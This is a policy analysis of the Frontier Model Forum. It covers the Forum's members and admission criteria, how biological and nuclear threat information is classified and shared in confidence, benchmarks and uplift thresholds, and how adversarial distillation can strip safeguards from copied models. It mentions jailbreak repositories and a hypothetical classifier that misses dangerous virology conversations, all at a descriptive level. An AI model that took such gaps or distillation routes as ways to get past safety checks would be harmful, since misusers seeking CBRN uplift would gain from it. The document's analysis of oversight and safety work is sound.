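# The Frontier Model Forum's membership and its closed channels for biological and nuclear threat information

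## What is the Frontier Model Forum, and what is biosecurity threat information?

The Frontier Model Forum is an American non-profit through which six AI companies cooperate on the most serious risks of their most capable models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on July 26, 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined on May 20, 2024, according to the news list in the Forum's *Publications*. It focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and advanced cyberattacks. Its members confidentially share some of what they learn about these threats.

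The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce. It pays no federal income tax on its members' dues and, unlike a charity, may serve the common interests of an industry. The Forum gives itself three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to facilitate information sharing "among government, academia, civil society and industry". The founders' plans in 2023 were somewhat wider. Their joint announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, also included plans to support uses of AI against climate change and cancer, and to build a public library of tests for frontier models. When sharing information, the founders committed to following responsible disclosure, a cybersecurity practice in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker before the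 public.

Chris Meserole, the executive director, runs the Forum, and a board of representatives from the member companies oversees it. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six board members: Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services, Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind, Polina Zvyagina of Meta, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Sasha Baker of OpenAI. Going by their titles, Sellitto, Larter, Zvyagina and Baker work in policy or public affairs. No government, university or outside developer has a seat on the board. Members' fees pay for the Forum, which had operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The Forum also manages what remains of the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million grant programme that its founding companies and several philanthropic donors set up in late 2023.

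The Forum's stated policy is that it does not lobby, but its publications include five written comments to US federal bodies and testimony in June 2026 before a House subcommittee on cybersecurity. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*, called the new Forum a trade organisation and interviewed Mark Fagan, a lecturer in public policy at Harvard, who said that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. By that definition the Forum lobbies, though its comments and testimony may not count under a narrower definition limited to pressing legislators over particular bills.

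Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a separate organisation, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which is easy to confuse with the Forum. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it is modelled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers.

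### The parts of threat information

Threat information is knowledge of how a model could help someone cause harm, and of how to detect or prevent that. For example, suppose a small company has trained a general-purpose model that does well in biology, and wants to know before release whether it would help a novice with practical work in virology. To find out and act on the answer, the company needs a threat model, a test set, a threshold and a safeguard.

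A threat model describes who might cause harm, by which steps, and where an AI model could help. The description of the person must be specific, because "a novice" is too vague to test. Anthropic's version, reprinted in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), covers people with a basic scientific education, some funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start. The steps must be specific too. The Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (December 2024) divides the creation of a biological threat into ideation, design, acquisition, building, release and amplification. It also separates general knowledge of biology from the knowledge, some of it tacit, that a person needs at a particular stage. This distinction matters to the small company because a model may answer every textbook question and still give no help at the stage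 where beginners fail.

Once the company has a threat model, it can choose its tests. The cheapest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that a program can usually mark automatically. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the research group SecureBio built with a grant from the AI Safety Fund, fits the example closely. Its 322 questions, many based on original photographs and microscope images, test whether a model can help troubleshoot practical work with viruses. The questions are not publicly available to buy or download. According to the Forum's annual report, safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can obtain them, so the small company would have to ask and be recognised as one of these.

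A benchmark tests the model alone, so it doesn't show what a person could do with it. The company would need a controlled study to measure that, with one group of volunteers using the model and another using ordinary resources such as internet search. The difference between the two groups' results is the model's "uplift". In a red-team exercise, experts act as misusers and probe the model, adjusting their approach as they go. This is the usual way to test whether existing protections hold under pressure.

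Scores mean little without a threshold, the level of ability at which a developer must test further or protect the model better. The Forum found in 2025 that its members' published policies set nearly the same threshold. A model reaches it by giving people with little scientific training significant help in obtaining, making or using biological threats, beyond what other resources already offer. Nobody has settled what "significant" means or which resources to compare against. As of May 2025, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI with the tools of 2021, and Amazon with whatever research and tools were publicly available.

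The choice of baseline can decide the result. Imagine that volunteers complete 20 per cent of a set of harmless laboratory-planning tasks with the internet of 2023, 35 per cent with today's free tools, and 45 per cent with the company's new model. The uplift is 25 percentage points against the older baseline and 10 against the newer one, for the same model and people. As the Forum pointed out, regularly updating the baseline can therefore hide growth in absolute capability, while a fixed baseline gradually stops reflecting what a misuser could find elsewhere. The Forum also cautioned against reading any such number as a measure of danger, because advice does not supply a laboratory or materials. Crossing the threshold is therefore mainly a reason for more assessment or stronger protection.

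If the model does cross it, the company needs safeguards, which are measures that reduce misuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) covers many of them. A developer can filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, or train the model to refuse certain requests. It can also run a classifier, a separate model that labels conversations as benign or concerning so that the company can block or review them. Finally, it can restrict who may use the model. Each safeguard has drawbacks. For example, filtering may remove knowledge that vaccine researchers want, and a classifier that is too strict will turn away legitimate scientists.

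Not every developer can use all of these. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify. Most Chinese laboratories release open-weight models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, whereas the leading American companies have mostly kept theirs proprietary. Once someone runs a copy on their own computer, the developer can no longer monitor the conversations or close the user's account. Training the model to refuse is also less robust, because the underlying ability remains and further training can bring it out again. If the small company in the example plans an open-weight release, it depends heavily on what it does before release, so it needs to know beforehand what to test for and what to filter.

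The company's knowledge also goes out of date. In July 2026 the Forum published *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief on AI agents that operate specialised biological software. The combination may have capabilities that testers miss when they examine the agent and the software separately, so a system could pass a test designed for chatbots and still need closer examination.

The Forum sorts the information its members exchange a little differently. One category covers vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that could let someone get around a model's protections. Another covers "threats", a term that can mislead because it refers to threats to the models themselves, such as attempts at unauthorised access or manipulation. Knowledge of what a model could contribute to a biological or nuclear weapon falls under "capabilities of concern". Threat information in the broad sense includes all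 three.

### Why some of it is hazardous

An information hazard is the risk that true information will reach people who could use it to do harm. The information doesn't have to be a recipe. For example, if the small company published the list of virology questions on which its model outperformed trained scientists, the list would help other testers, but misusers could also learn from it which model to choose and what to ask. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* adds a related idea, the attention hazard, in which a report may do harm simply by drawing attention to a form of misuse that few people had considered.

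These concerns limit what the Forum releases. According to its *AI-Bio Workstream*, it publishes material on biological threats only after domain experts have reviewed it. For a second AI Safety Fund benchmark, the firm Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 test prompts on bacterial threats. The annual report describes this dataset as forthcoming, pending a review for information hazards.

### Sharing, reporting and response

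Knowledge about dangerous models moves through several channels, and people often use their names interchangeably. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, sets out the differences and will matter for any question of law.

Information sharing is continuous and voluntary, and participants both give and receive information, usually before anything has gone wrong. The small company would be sharing information if it told other developers that a certain kind of virology question was getting past its classifier. In incident reporting, a developer notifies a designated authority that something serious enough to meet a set definition has happened, such as a user obtaining dangerous help. A law or an agreement normally requires the developer to do this. The information flows one way, and its purpose is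 oversight. Incident response is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it. The company's engineers would close the gap and suspend the user's account, perhaps with help from outside specialists or a government agency.

The Forum argued for keeping voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting. It said companies would tell competitors less about weaknesses if doing so could oblige them to notify a regulator. It therefore wanted companies to share near-misses and early warning signs voluntarily, and mandatory reports to cover only precisely defined incidents. The reasoning is plausible, and fear of legal exposure discourages candour in other industries too. The arrangement also suits the Forum's members, because information shared voluntarily reaches a regulator only if they choose to pass it on. The Forum's own channel is based on a voluntary agreement from March 2025.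 So far the Forum has piloted it only among its six members, though it says it is working to include other frontier companies.

Governments also hold threat information. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government body that tests AI models with their developers. In 2024, CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model, including its biological capabilities, before release. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) oversees the US nuclear stockpile and holds classified knowledge of weapons.

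### The dispute over closed channels

One argument for keeping these channels closed is that nobody can take back a finding once it is public. A threat model detailed enough to guide a tester may also guide an attacker, and a biological attack could do harm that no gain in scientific openness would offset. A limited group of companies, agencies and researchers can use the information to improve tests and safeguards without making it public. Confidentiality also affects how much members share. The Forum's brief of May 2026 notes that sharing quickly loses value when participants fear penalties or competitive disadvantage. A company is unlikely to describe its own model's weak points to rivals unless it trusts them to keep quiet, and if the Forum opened the channel to everyone, members might stop sharing anything important.

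The case against keeping threat information among members is that a misuser will look for the least protected model, so safety at six companies is not enough. On this view, members harm their own aims by keeping outsiders ignorant. The Forum itself has acknowledged in its work on safeguards that protections on proprietary models may eventually become obsolete if other developers train equally capable models with none. Critics also doubt that large companies will always keep secret only what safety requires. Aidan Gomez, who heads the AI developer Cohere, argued that the leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety could preserve their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). He was discussing standards rather than threat information, but the same commercial motive could affect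 both. Members already use the Forum to exchange information about rivals who copy their models, a practice that affects their revenue as well as public safety.

The objection is even stronger for open-weight developers, because they cannot recall copies of their weights after publishing them. A company that serves its model from its own computers can discover a gap after release and close it the same day. Open-weight developers therefore have the greatest need to know in advance which capabilities to look for.

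## Who can join the Forum, and who is left out?

Any company that meets three published criteria may apply to join the Frontier Model Forum. It has six members so far, all large American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given to a House subcommittee in June 2026, lists these members and says all six are party to the information-sharing agreement.

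The Frontier Model Forum's list of news and publications, whose newest item is dated July 31, 2026, shows no new members since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In November 2026 the Forum released a scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards). The announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, quoted executives from five members but none from Meta. This is weak evidence that Meta has left, since it may simply not have supplied a quotation.

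Companies outside the Forum include xAI, which makes the Grok models; Nvidia, a chipmaker that also trains its own models; Mistral in France; and Cohere in Canada. No Chinese laboratory is a member, although DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and Xiaomi make some of the strongest open-weight models. The Forum also has no members among the universities and non-profit institutes that train models for research.

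### The criteria one by one

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, as of June 2025, describes the membership rules most fully. The Forum's later annual report repeats the page's three headings (capability, a track record of safety, and intention to contribute) without the detail.

To meet the capability requirement, an applicant must provide evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. A cloud company that serves another developer's frontier model to many customers could therefore qualify without having trained one. Because the requirement refers to ability, a well-funded company might also be able to apply before its first release. A university group would probably not qualify, even if its research were excellent, because it lacks the computing power to train or serve a model of that size.

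As part of the required track record, an applicant must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and must publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. This costs little money, but it excludes a company whose leaders think the risks are exaggerated and won't acknowledge them publicly.

The applicant must also show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their lifecycle, and that a review may delay or suspend deployment. An open-weight developer can delay a release but can't suspend it afterwards, because it can't recall the weights. The Forum doesn't say how it would apply the rule in that case. It could sensibly read the rule as requiring a stricter review before release, and several existing members presumably already meet it that way for the open-weight models they publish.

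The applicant must also show that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society. The Forum sets no minimum level of support. A large company can point to grants and outside testing contracts, while a small one would have to find both an evaluator willing to examine its model and staff to work with that evaluator.

Finally, a member must take part in the Forum's workshops and activities and support its safety work financially for at least three years.

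These rules do not mention a company's nationality or size, or whether it releases its model weights. They leave the Forum a good deal of discretion. It publishes no scoring system, decision timetable or appeals procedure, and it invites interested companies to enquire by email. Representatives of the members make up its board, so an applicant's competitors oversee the organisation that judges its application.

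### How the rules have changed since 2023

The founders' original list of conditions was shorter and vaguer. According to a copy of the launch text on Longterm Wiki, membership was open to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety, and are willing to help with joint initiatives and with running the Forum. Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development*, a news report from August 2023, also listed a willingness to share research and information. The founders said they welcomed other organisations that qualified.

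Since then the Forum has made its capability rule easier to meet and its safety rule harder. In 2023 an applicant had to develop *and* deploy frontier models, whereas now either is enough. The founders also defined a frontier model as one that would "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, almost no company could have met this definition for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led its index of model capability for roughly a year after March 2023, so when the Forum launched that July, three of its four founders had no model of their own that beat the best existing one on this measure. The founders presumably didn't mean the definition so strictly, but it gave outsiders no usable standard.

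In 2023, the Forum asked for a general "strong commitment" to safety. Applicants must now be able to produce a set of documents and processes. This makes the decision less arbitrary, because a company can check most of the requirements itself, but it creates more work for a company without a policy department. The Forum also now requires a three-year financial commitment, whereas the launch text asked only for support.

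### Is capability the obstacle?

For membership, the Forum now defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison may use ordinary performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. The Forum says it deliberately made the definition broader than the current state of the art to include more organisations that can contribute.

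A model meets the definition on a given date if it scores higher than every model that was widely available 12 months earlier.

The Forum names no particular benchmark, but the Epoch Capabilities Index is convenient because it combines many tests into a single score. Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the record in December 2025, with a score of 153.4. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, released on December 11, did not beat it, scoring between 152 and 153 according to Epoch AI. By this measure, a model needs more than 153.4 to count as frontier in December 2026.

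The best open-weight models probably exceed that bar comfortably. Epoch AI found that the record score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which would put the best closed model at about 167.4 in December 2026. In May 2026, it separately estimated that the leading open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Subtracting 8 points gives 159.4, which is 6 points above the bar.

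This projection uses two averages that don't fit together perfectly. At 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points corresponds to nearly seven months rather than four, though both are well under 12 months. The index is also uncertain, and scores move a little between editions. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with a range from about 151.5 to 158.4. The projected score for the best open-weight model is just above the top of that range.

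GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026, gives a more direct test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares it with proprietary models on the Intelligence Index, a different composite score published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 51. The first proprietary model to reach that level was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. Every proprietary model that had been available for a year therefore scored lower, so GLM-5.2 met the Forum's definition when it came out. On this index, it would continue to do so until about March 2027, when GPT-5.4 will have been available for 12 months.

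Other measurements produce longer lags, as the table shows. The last column is the 12 months that the Forum allows minus the lag.

| Comparison | Lag in months | Months to spare |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 against proprietary models, June 2026 (yaroslavvb) | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| Open-weight against closed models, general capability, from January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 | 8 |
| Open-weight against closed models, cyber capability, October 2026 (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*) | 6 to 7 | 5 to 6 |
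| Chinese against US models since 2023, average (Epoch AI) | 7 | 5 |
| Chinese against US models since 2023, widest gap (Epoch AI) | 14 | none |

Such comparisons may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI cautions that developers of open-weight models may tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, so the true gap could be larger. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's estimate of four months gives eight, which still passes, but doubling the cyber figure gives 12 to 14 months, which doesn't. Doubling is probably too large a correction for Epoch's numbers, though, because Epoch already runs some of its own evaluations to limit the problem.

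The size of the gap also depends on which tests are used. CAISI, the US government's testing body, found a larger gap than Epoch did when it examined DeepSeek's V4 model. Interconnects AI, a newsletter that follows open models, traced much of the difference to three of CAISI's nine benchmarks, one of them private. It estimated that, since DeepSeek released its R1 model, the gap on Epoch's index has been roughly three to seven months. The Forum's wording would allow it to choose different tests from Epoch's, which could lead it to a different answer.

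Even so, a lack of capability probably isn't what keeps the leading open-weight developers out. In April 2026 the three highest-scoring open-weight models were Kimi K2.6, MiMo V2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Artificial Analysis, 2026), all from companies outside the Forum. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic problems, they scored 34 to 36 per cent, well behind the 44 per cent scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 was a new model, and the Forum asks applicants only to beat models that are at least a year old.

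These results describe the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, and don't show that other outsiders, such as Mistral or Cohere, would pass. A small company that adapts someone else's open-weight model for a particular use might have no frontier model of its own. On Epoch's trend, the bar also rises by 14 points a year, so a model 6 points above it would fall below after about five months. The Forum has not said whether it retests existing members.

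### What membership costs

The Forum has published no fee schedule. If all six members had paid equal shares of its operating revenue ($2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025), each would have paid about $330,000 for 2024 and $500,000 for 2025. At the 2025 rate, the minimum three-year commitment would cost $1.5 million. These figures are only illustrative, because the Forum may charge larger companies more, and Amazon and Meta were not members for all of 2024.

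Dues of half a million dollars a year are a minor expense for a company that trains models with a trillion parameters, but they would be a serious one for a university laboratory or a young company. The AI Safety Fund gave slightly more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in its second round, or about $473,000 each, according to the Frontier Model Forum's annual report. An academic group paying an equal share of the dues would therefore spend more in one year than the average recipient got for an entire project.

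Membership fees are only part of the expense. An applicant also needs staff to write and maintain its safety guidelines, run reviews, deal with outside evaluators and attend working groups. Paying these staff could cost a small developer more than the fees.

The Forum has no obvious financial reason to keep such companies out. If its budget stayed at $3 million, a seventh member paying an equal share would lower everyone's contribution to about $430,000. The Forum could also charge a small company much less without endangering its budget, but it advertises no reduced rate, so whether it would offer one is unknown.

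### Who has applied?

No public evidence shows that any company has applied and been refused, or has considered membership and decided against it. The Forum doesn't publish applications, so each absence has several possible explanations. The members may have excluded Mistral by rejecting its application, or Mistral may never have applied because it judged the benefits too small, the cost too high or association with its larger rivals unwelcome. Aidan Gomez's suspicion of the leading laboratories' motives could make membership unattractive to Cohere, but he has not given it as a reason for staying out.

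Politics and law seem more likely than capability or money to keep the Chinese laboratories out. Meserole told Congress that foreign rivals speed up their development through adversarial distillation, the unauthorised training of one model on another's outputs. He named DeepSeek as a company that others have accused of this. He also asked for clearer guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law. American members would be reluctant to exchange sensitive findings with a company they accuse of copying them, and might break the law if they did. None of this appears in the Forum's published criteria, so a Chinese developer could meet them all and still have little prospect of joining.

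xAI and Nvidia are harder to explain. Both have American headquarters and ample resources, and both have recently entered another safety arrangement with most of the Forum's members. On September 29, 2026 they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, together with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. As the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* describes it, signatories should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team oversee those controls, commission independent assessments, and report to a committee of the board. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

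At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If xAI and Nvidia do so, they will have some of the evidence of internal review and outside assessment that the Forum asks for. If they still don't join, that would look more like a choice, by them or by the Forum, than a failure to qualify. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but did not sign the accord. The industry's safety groups only partly overlap, so a company excluded from one may still belong to another.

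### Open-weight models inside the Forum

Some Forum members release models with open weights. Meta has done so with Llama, Google with Gemma, Microsoft with Phi and OpenAI with gpt-oss. These companies receive the Forum's confidential information, while Mistral and Z.ai make similar releases without access to it.

The Forum's members also disagree about how far openness should go. In July 2026, Microsoft and Meta joined Nvidia and 22 other signatories in an open letter defending open-weight AI, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). Whether an open-weight developer receives the threat information depends on whether its firm is a Forum member, not on what it does with its weights.

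### Should admission be selective?

Small groups keep secrets more easily. Six members form 15 pairs that have to trust each other, and 12 would form 66. Each new member also adds employees who might leak a finding and, if its network is poorly defended, another place where an intruder might steal it. The Forum therefore has good reason to ask what an applicant has done about safety before giving it access to the channel.

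The capability rule has a similar defence. Companies at the frontier encounter new dangers first and have information to offer in return. Members would have little reason to be frank with a company that only took information. The prospect of membership may also persuade some developers to publish guidelines and submit to outside evaluation, although there are no known cases of this.

Critics reply that such requirements suit companies that already meet them. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the large laboratories already have the teams and procedures the White House accord calls for, while open-weight developers, mid-sized competitors and independent researchers would have to pay to build them. This argument applies less strongly to the Forum's rules on review processes and outside evaluation. The critic's main worry is that Congress will turn the accord into law, which would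 bind everyone, whereas a company that ignores the Forum's criteria can still sell its models and loses only the benefits of membership.

How much a non-member loses depends on whether it can get the same knowledge elsewhere, and some channels are open to non-members. The Forum invites outside specialists to its biosafety working groups, which the annual report says met every two months, and is taking public comments on its jailbreak scale until December 21, 2026. Commenting lets outsiders influence a finished document but doesn't give them the confidential findings behind it.

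The 12-month rule has another problem that reciprocity doesn't resolve. It compares a developer with its competitors, but the danger from a model depends on its absolute capabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that models begin to give novices significant help with biological weapons at a score of 150 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's o3 scored about 147 in April 2025, so at 14 points a year the leading companies would have reached 150 that summer. A developer 14 months behind them would have reached it in the autumn of 2026. By then it would have needed to know what the leaders learned a year earlier, but its model would have been too weak, under the Forum's definition, for it to join.

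## What do members share with one another, and on what terms?

All six Forum members signed the information-sharing agreement in March 2025. It allows them to tell one another in confidence about flaws in frontier models, attempts to break into or manipulate those models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum has described the agreement in several short documents but has not published its text.

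The agreement took about a year to prepare. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum worked with the companies' experts and lawyers to decide what the exchange should cover and what legal protection it needed. It also tried a simpler arrangement based on members' publications, helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on malicious users. The agreement lets members exchange material they don't intend to publish.

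### The three categories

The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats to the models themselves, and capabilities of concern, such as helping with CBRN weapons. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and deliberately corrupted training data. Information about a threat can include who is responsible. The wording has barely changed since 2025, and the same categories appear on *FMF Information Sharing*, the Frontier Model Forum's standing page about the agreement.

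Members may exchange "artifacts" related to vulnerabilities as well as descriptions of them, according to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. These artifacts presumably include the text of working jailbreaks. A working example lets another company's engineers test whether their own model has a weakness, instead of only telling them that the weakness exists.

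The Frontier Model Forum deliberately kept the scope of sharing narrow. In its May 2026 brief, it argued that vague mandates overwhelm participants with low-value reports, and that well-defined categories bring together the teams who build the defences.

### The legal and technical arrangements

The Forum says it built a legal and technical system that lets members exchange information candidly while protecting their intellectual property and complying with antitrust law. It has not explained how the system works, who at each company has access, or what happens to a member that breaks the rules. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a legal paper on cooperation between AI companies, Felstead (2025) noted that very few details were public. Since then, the Forum has published little more than a list of permitted uses.

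In written testimony to Congress titled *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) called the arrangement a voluntary "side agreement". The phrase suggests a contract that supplements the ordinary membership terms. If so, an outside company might be able to sign it without joining the Forum.

Without the agreement's text, outsiders can't tell whether a company may keep receiving information if it never contributes any.

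### The nine permitted uses

In May 2026, 14 months after the signing, the Frontier Model Forum published the purposes for which a recipient may use shared information.

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve detection systems and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Change safety-related training, for example by generating data to close a known gap |
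| Incident response | Prepare countermeasures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Design benchmarks and red-team exercises |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Support research and independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance development | Inform internal policies, governance and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Detect unusual behaviour, unauthorised access or possible misuse |
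| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix security gaps in its own systems |

The entries on evaluations, safeguards and compliance procedures are directly relevant to the claim that the Forum denies outsiders knowledge they need. Members may use one another's findings for all three tasks, and a small developer outside the Forum with a capable biology model faces the same tasks. If one member learns that a rival's test failed to detect a dangerous ability, it can correct its own test before releasing a model and revise its compliance procedures to match. An outsider would have to discover the fault itself or wait for someone to publish it.

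However, the list doesn't show whether members have done any of the things it permits. For example, members are allowed to use shared findings to improve their biological tests, but they might not have received any findings good enough to make a difference.

The list presumably also rules out using a rival's findings to make the recipient's own model better at biology in general, or to persuade customers that the rival's product is unsafe. Some breaches would be hard to detect, because engineers who learn which scientific questions a rival's model handles badly can't easily forget them when they return to ordinary product development.

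### How a biological finding could travel

Suppose a member, Company A, tests an unreleased model and finds that it gives novices much more practical help with virology than its predecessor did. The company also finds that its classifier misses many of the conversations where the model gives such help. These findings might then reach the other members as follows.

1. Company A decides to share the finding. The agreement is voluntary, so the company could also keep quiet (documented). Its safety staff and lawyers probably decide together (inferred).
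2. Staff sort the finding into the agreement's categories. The published definitions cover both parts of it: the help for novices is a capability of concern, and the gap in the classifier is a vulnerability (documented).
3. They remove commercial details, such as the release date and the way the company trained the model. The Forum says its system protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law, which would be difficult without a step like this (inferred).
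4. Company A sends the finding through the Forum's confidential system. The system exists, and members have used it to share collections of jailbreaks (documented). A biological finding might go into a similar collection or come up at a meeting (inferred).
5. The other five members receive it. Meserole has described the mechanism as multilateral, which suggests that everyone does, but the Forum has not said whether a sender can choose the recipients (inferred).
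6. Company B adds virology questions to its tests, retrains its own classifier and updates its internal procedures. The agreement permits all of this (documented). No public example shows a member doing so with a biological finding (inferred).
7. The finding stays among the members. The Forum restricted the exchange to them in 2025, and in 2026 it described the sharing as a pilot among the six (documented). A government agency would learn of the finding only if one of the companies told it separately (inferred).

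The last step follows from the Forum's limited role. At a May 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, the Frontier Model Forum said it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. But many developers have their own voluntary channels to CAISI, according to Meserole, so Company A could warn the government directly.

### What the first year produced

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had successfully shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. A repository has an advantage over occasional warnings because a company can test each new model against the whole collection before releasing it.

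For biology, the most relevant result is a set of resources on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack might ask the same question about growing a virus. The Forum used the agreement to develop practice documents on how models should respond to these prompts, along with datasets for testing them, covering both biological and cyber risks. Any developer of a capable model has to decide how to answer such questions, and one that decides alone is more likely to turn away scientists or help someone who intends harm.

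The Forum said it aimed to share more about these resources later in 2026. Its list of publications up to July 31, 2026 includes a brief on multilingual tests for CBRN and cyber risks, but no title about dual-use prompts. The jailbreak scale it released in November deals with cybersecurity. The Forum may prefer to circulate the biological material privately, since the February update also mentioned plans to share tools too sensitive to publish.

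In February, the Forum said that the shared information had "supported firms' efforts" to make their models safer. By May, it was making a stronger claim, reporting "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It gave no example of an improvement either time.

Outsiders can't check these claims. The Forum has not said how many findings members exchanged, how many concerned biology, or whether all six companies contributed. No outside auditor has publicly reported on the channel.

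Publishing a detailed list of findings would be an information hazard, but publishing an annual count for each category would carry much less risk. A low count wouldn't necessarily mean the channels were failing, since Meserole advised Congress that such channels should favour useful signals over volume. An auditor bound by confidentiality could also check whether members had changed their tests or safeguards because of the information they received.

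The missing figures matter for the dispute over exclusion. Outsiders are missing a great deal if members regularly exchange biological test results, but less in biology than critics might suppose if most exchanges concern jailbreaks and cyberattacks.

### Sharing information about copied models

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models through distillation, which means training a "student" model on a "teacher" model's outputs. According to the report, which the Hindustan Times carried, the companies hoped to identify those responsible and stop them. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, and much of the account came from unnamed people. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Washington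 think tank FDD, welcomed the effort and described it as an announcement by the three companies, although only OpenAI had confirmed its part to Bloomberg.

Six weeks earlier, the Forum had set out its view of the problem in a brief, *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). It distinguished authorised distillation, which a company carries out on its own models or under a permissive licence, from adversarial distillation, which often involves covert access and a breach of the developer's terms. The methods can all serve legitimate purposes, so a developer has difficulty telling a copier from a busy customer. Sharing information could help, because a copier who spreads requests across several companies may look ordinary to each of them.

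The Forum treats adversarial distillation as a safety problem because a model trained on another model's outputs can acquire its abilities without its safeguards. Suppose a member trains a model to refuse dangerous requests about pathogens and adds a classifier to catch any that get through. A copy trained on the model's ordinary scientific answers may gain much of its skill but little of its tendency to refuse, and it won't include the classifier. The brief lists scientific reasoning among the common targets of distillation and notes that transferring it could affect fields relevant to CBRN weapons. If whoever made the copy then publishes its weights, anyone can use it.

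This argument is sound as far as it goes, but the Forum's definition doesn't quite match it. The definition depends on permission, while the danger comes from missing safeguards. Under the definition, a company that distils an open-weight model under a permissive licence is engaged in authorised distillation even if its safeguards are poor, and a company that copies a proprietary model without permission is an adversary even if its safeguards are good.

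The members also have a strong commercial interest, which the brief does not mention. The Hindustan Times report described American companies' fears that imitations would undercut them on price and take their customers. It also cited an estimate by US officials that unauthorised distillation costs Silicon Valley's AI companies billions of dollars in profit each year, though the figure came from one unnamed person. In a memo to Congress, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that researchers commonly consider distillation legitimate so long as its users are not trying to build a commercial competitor to the original.

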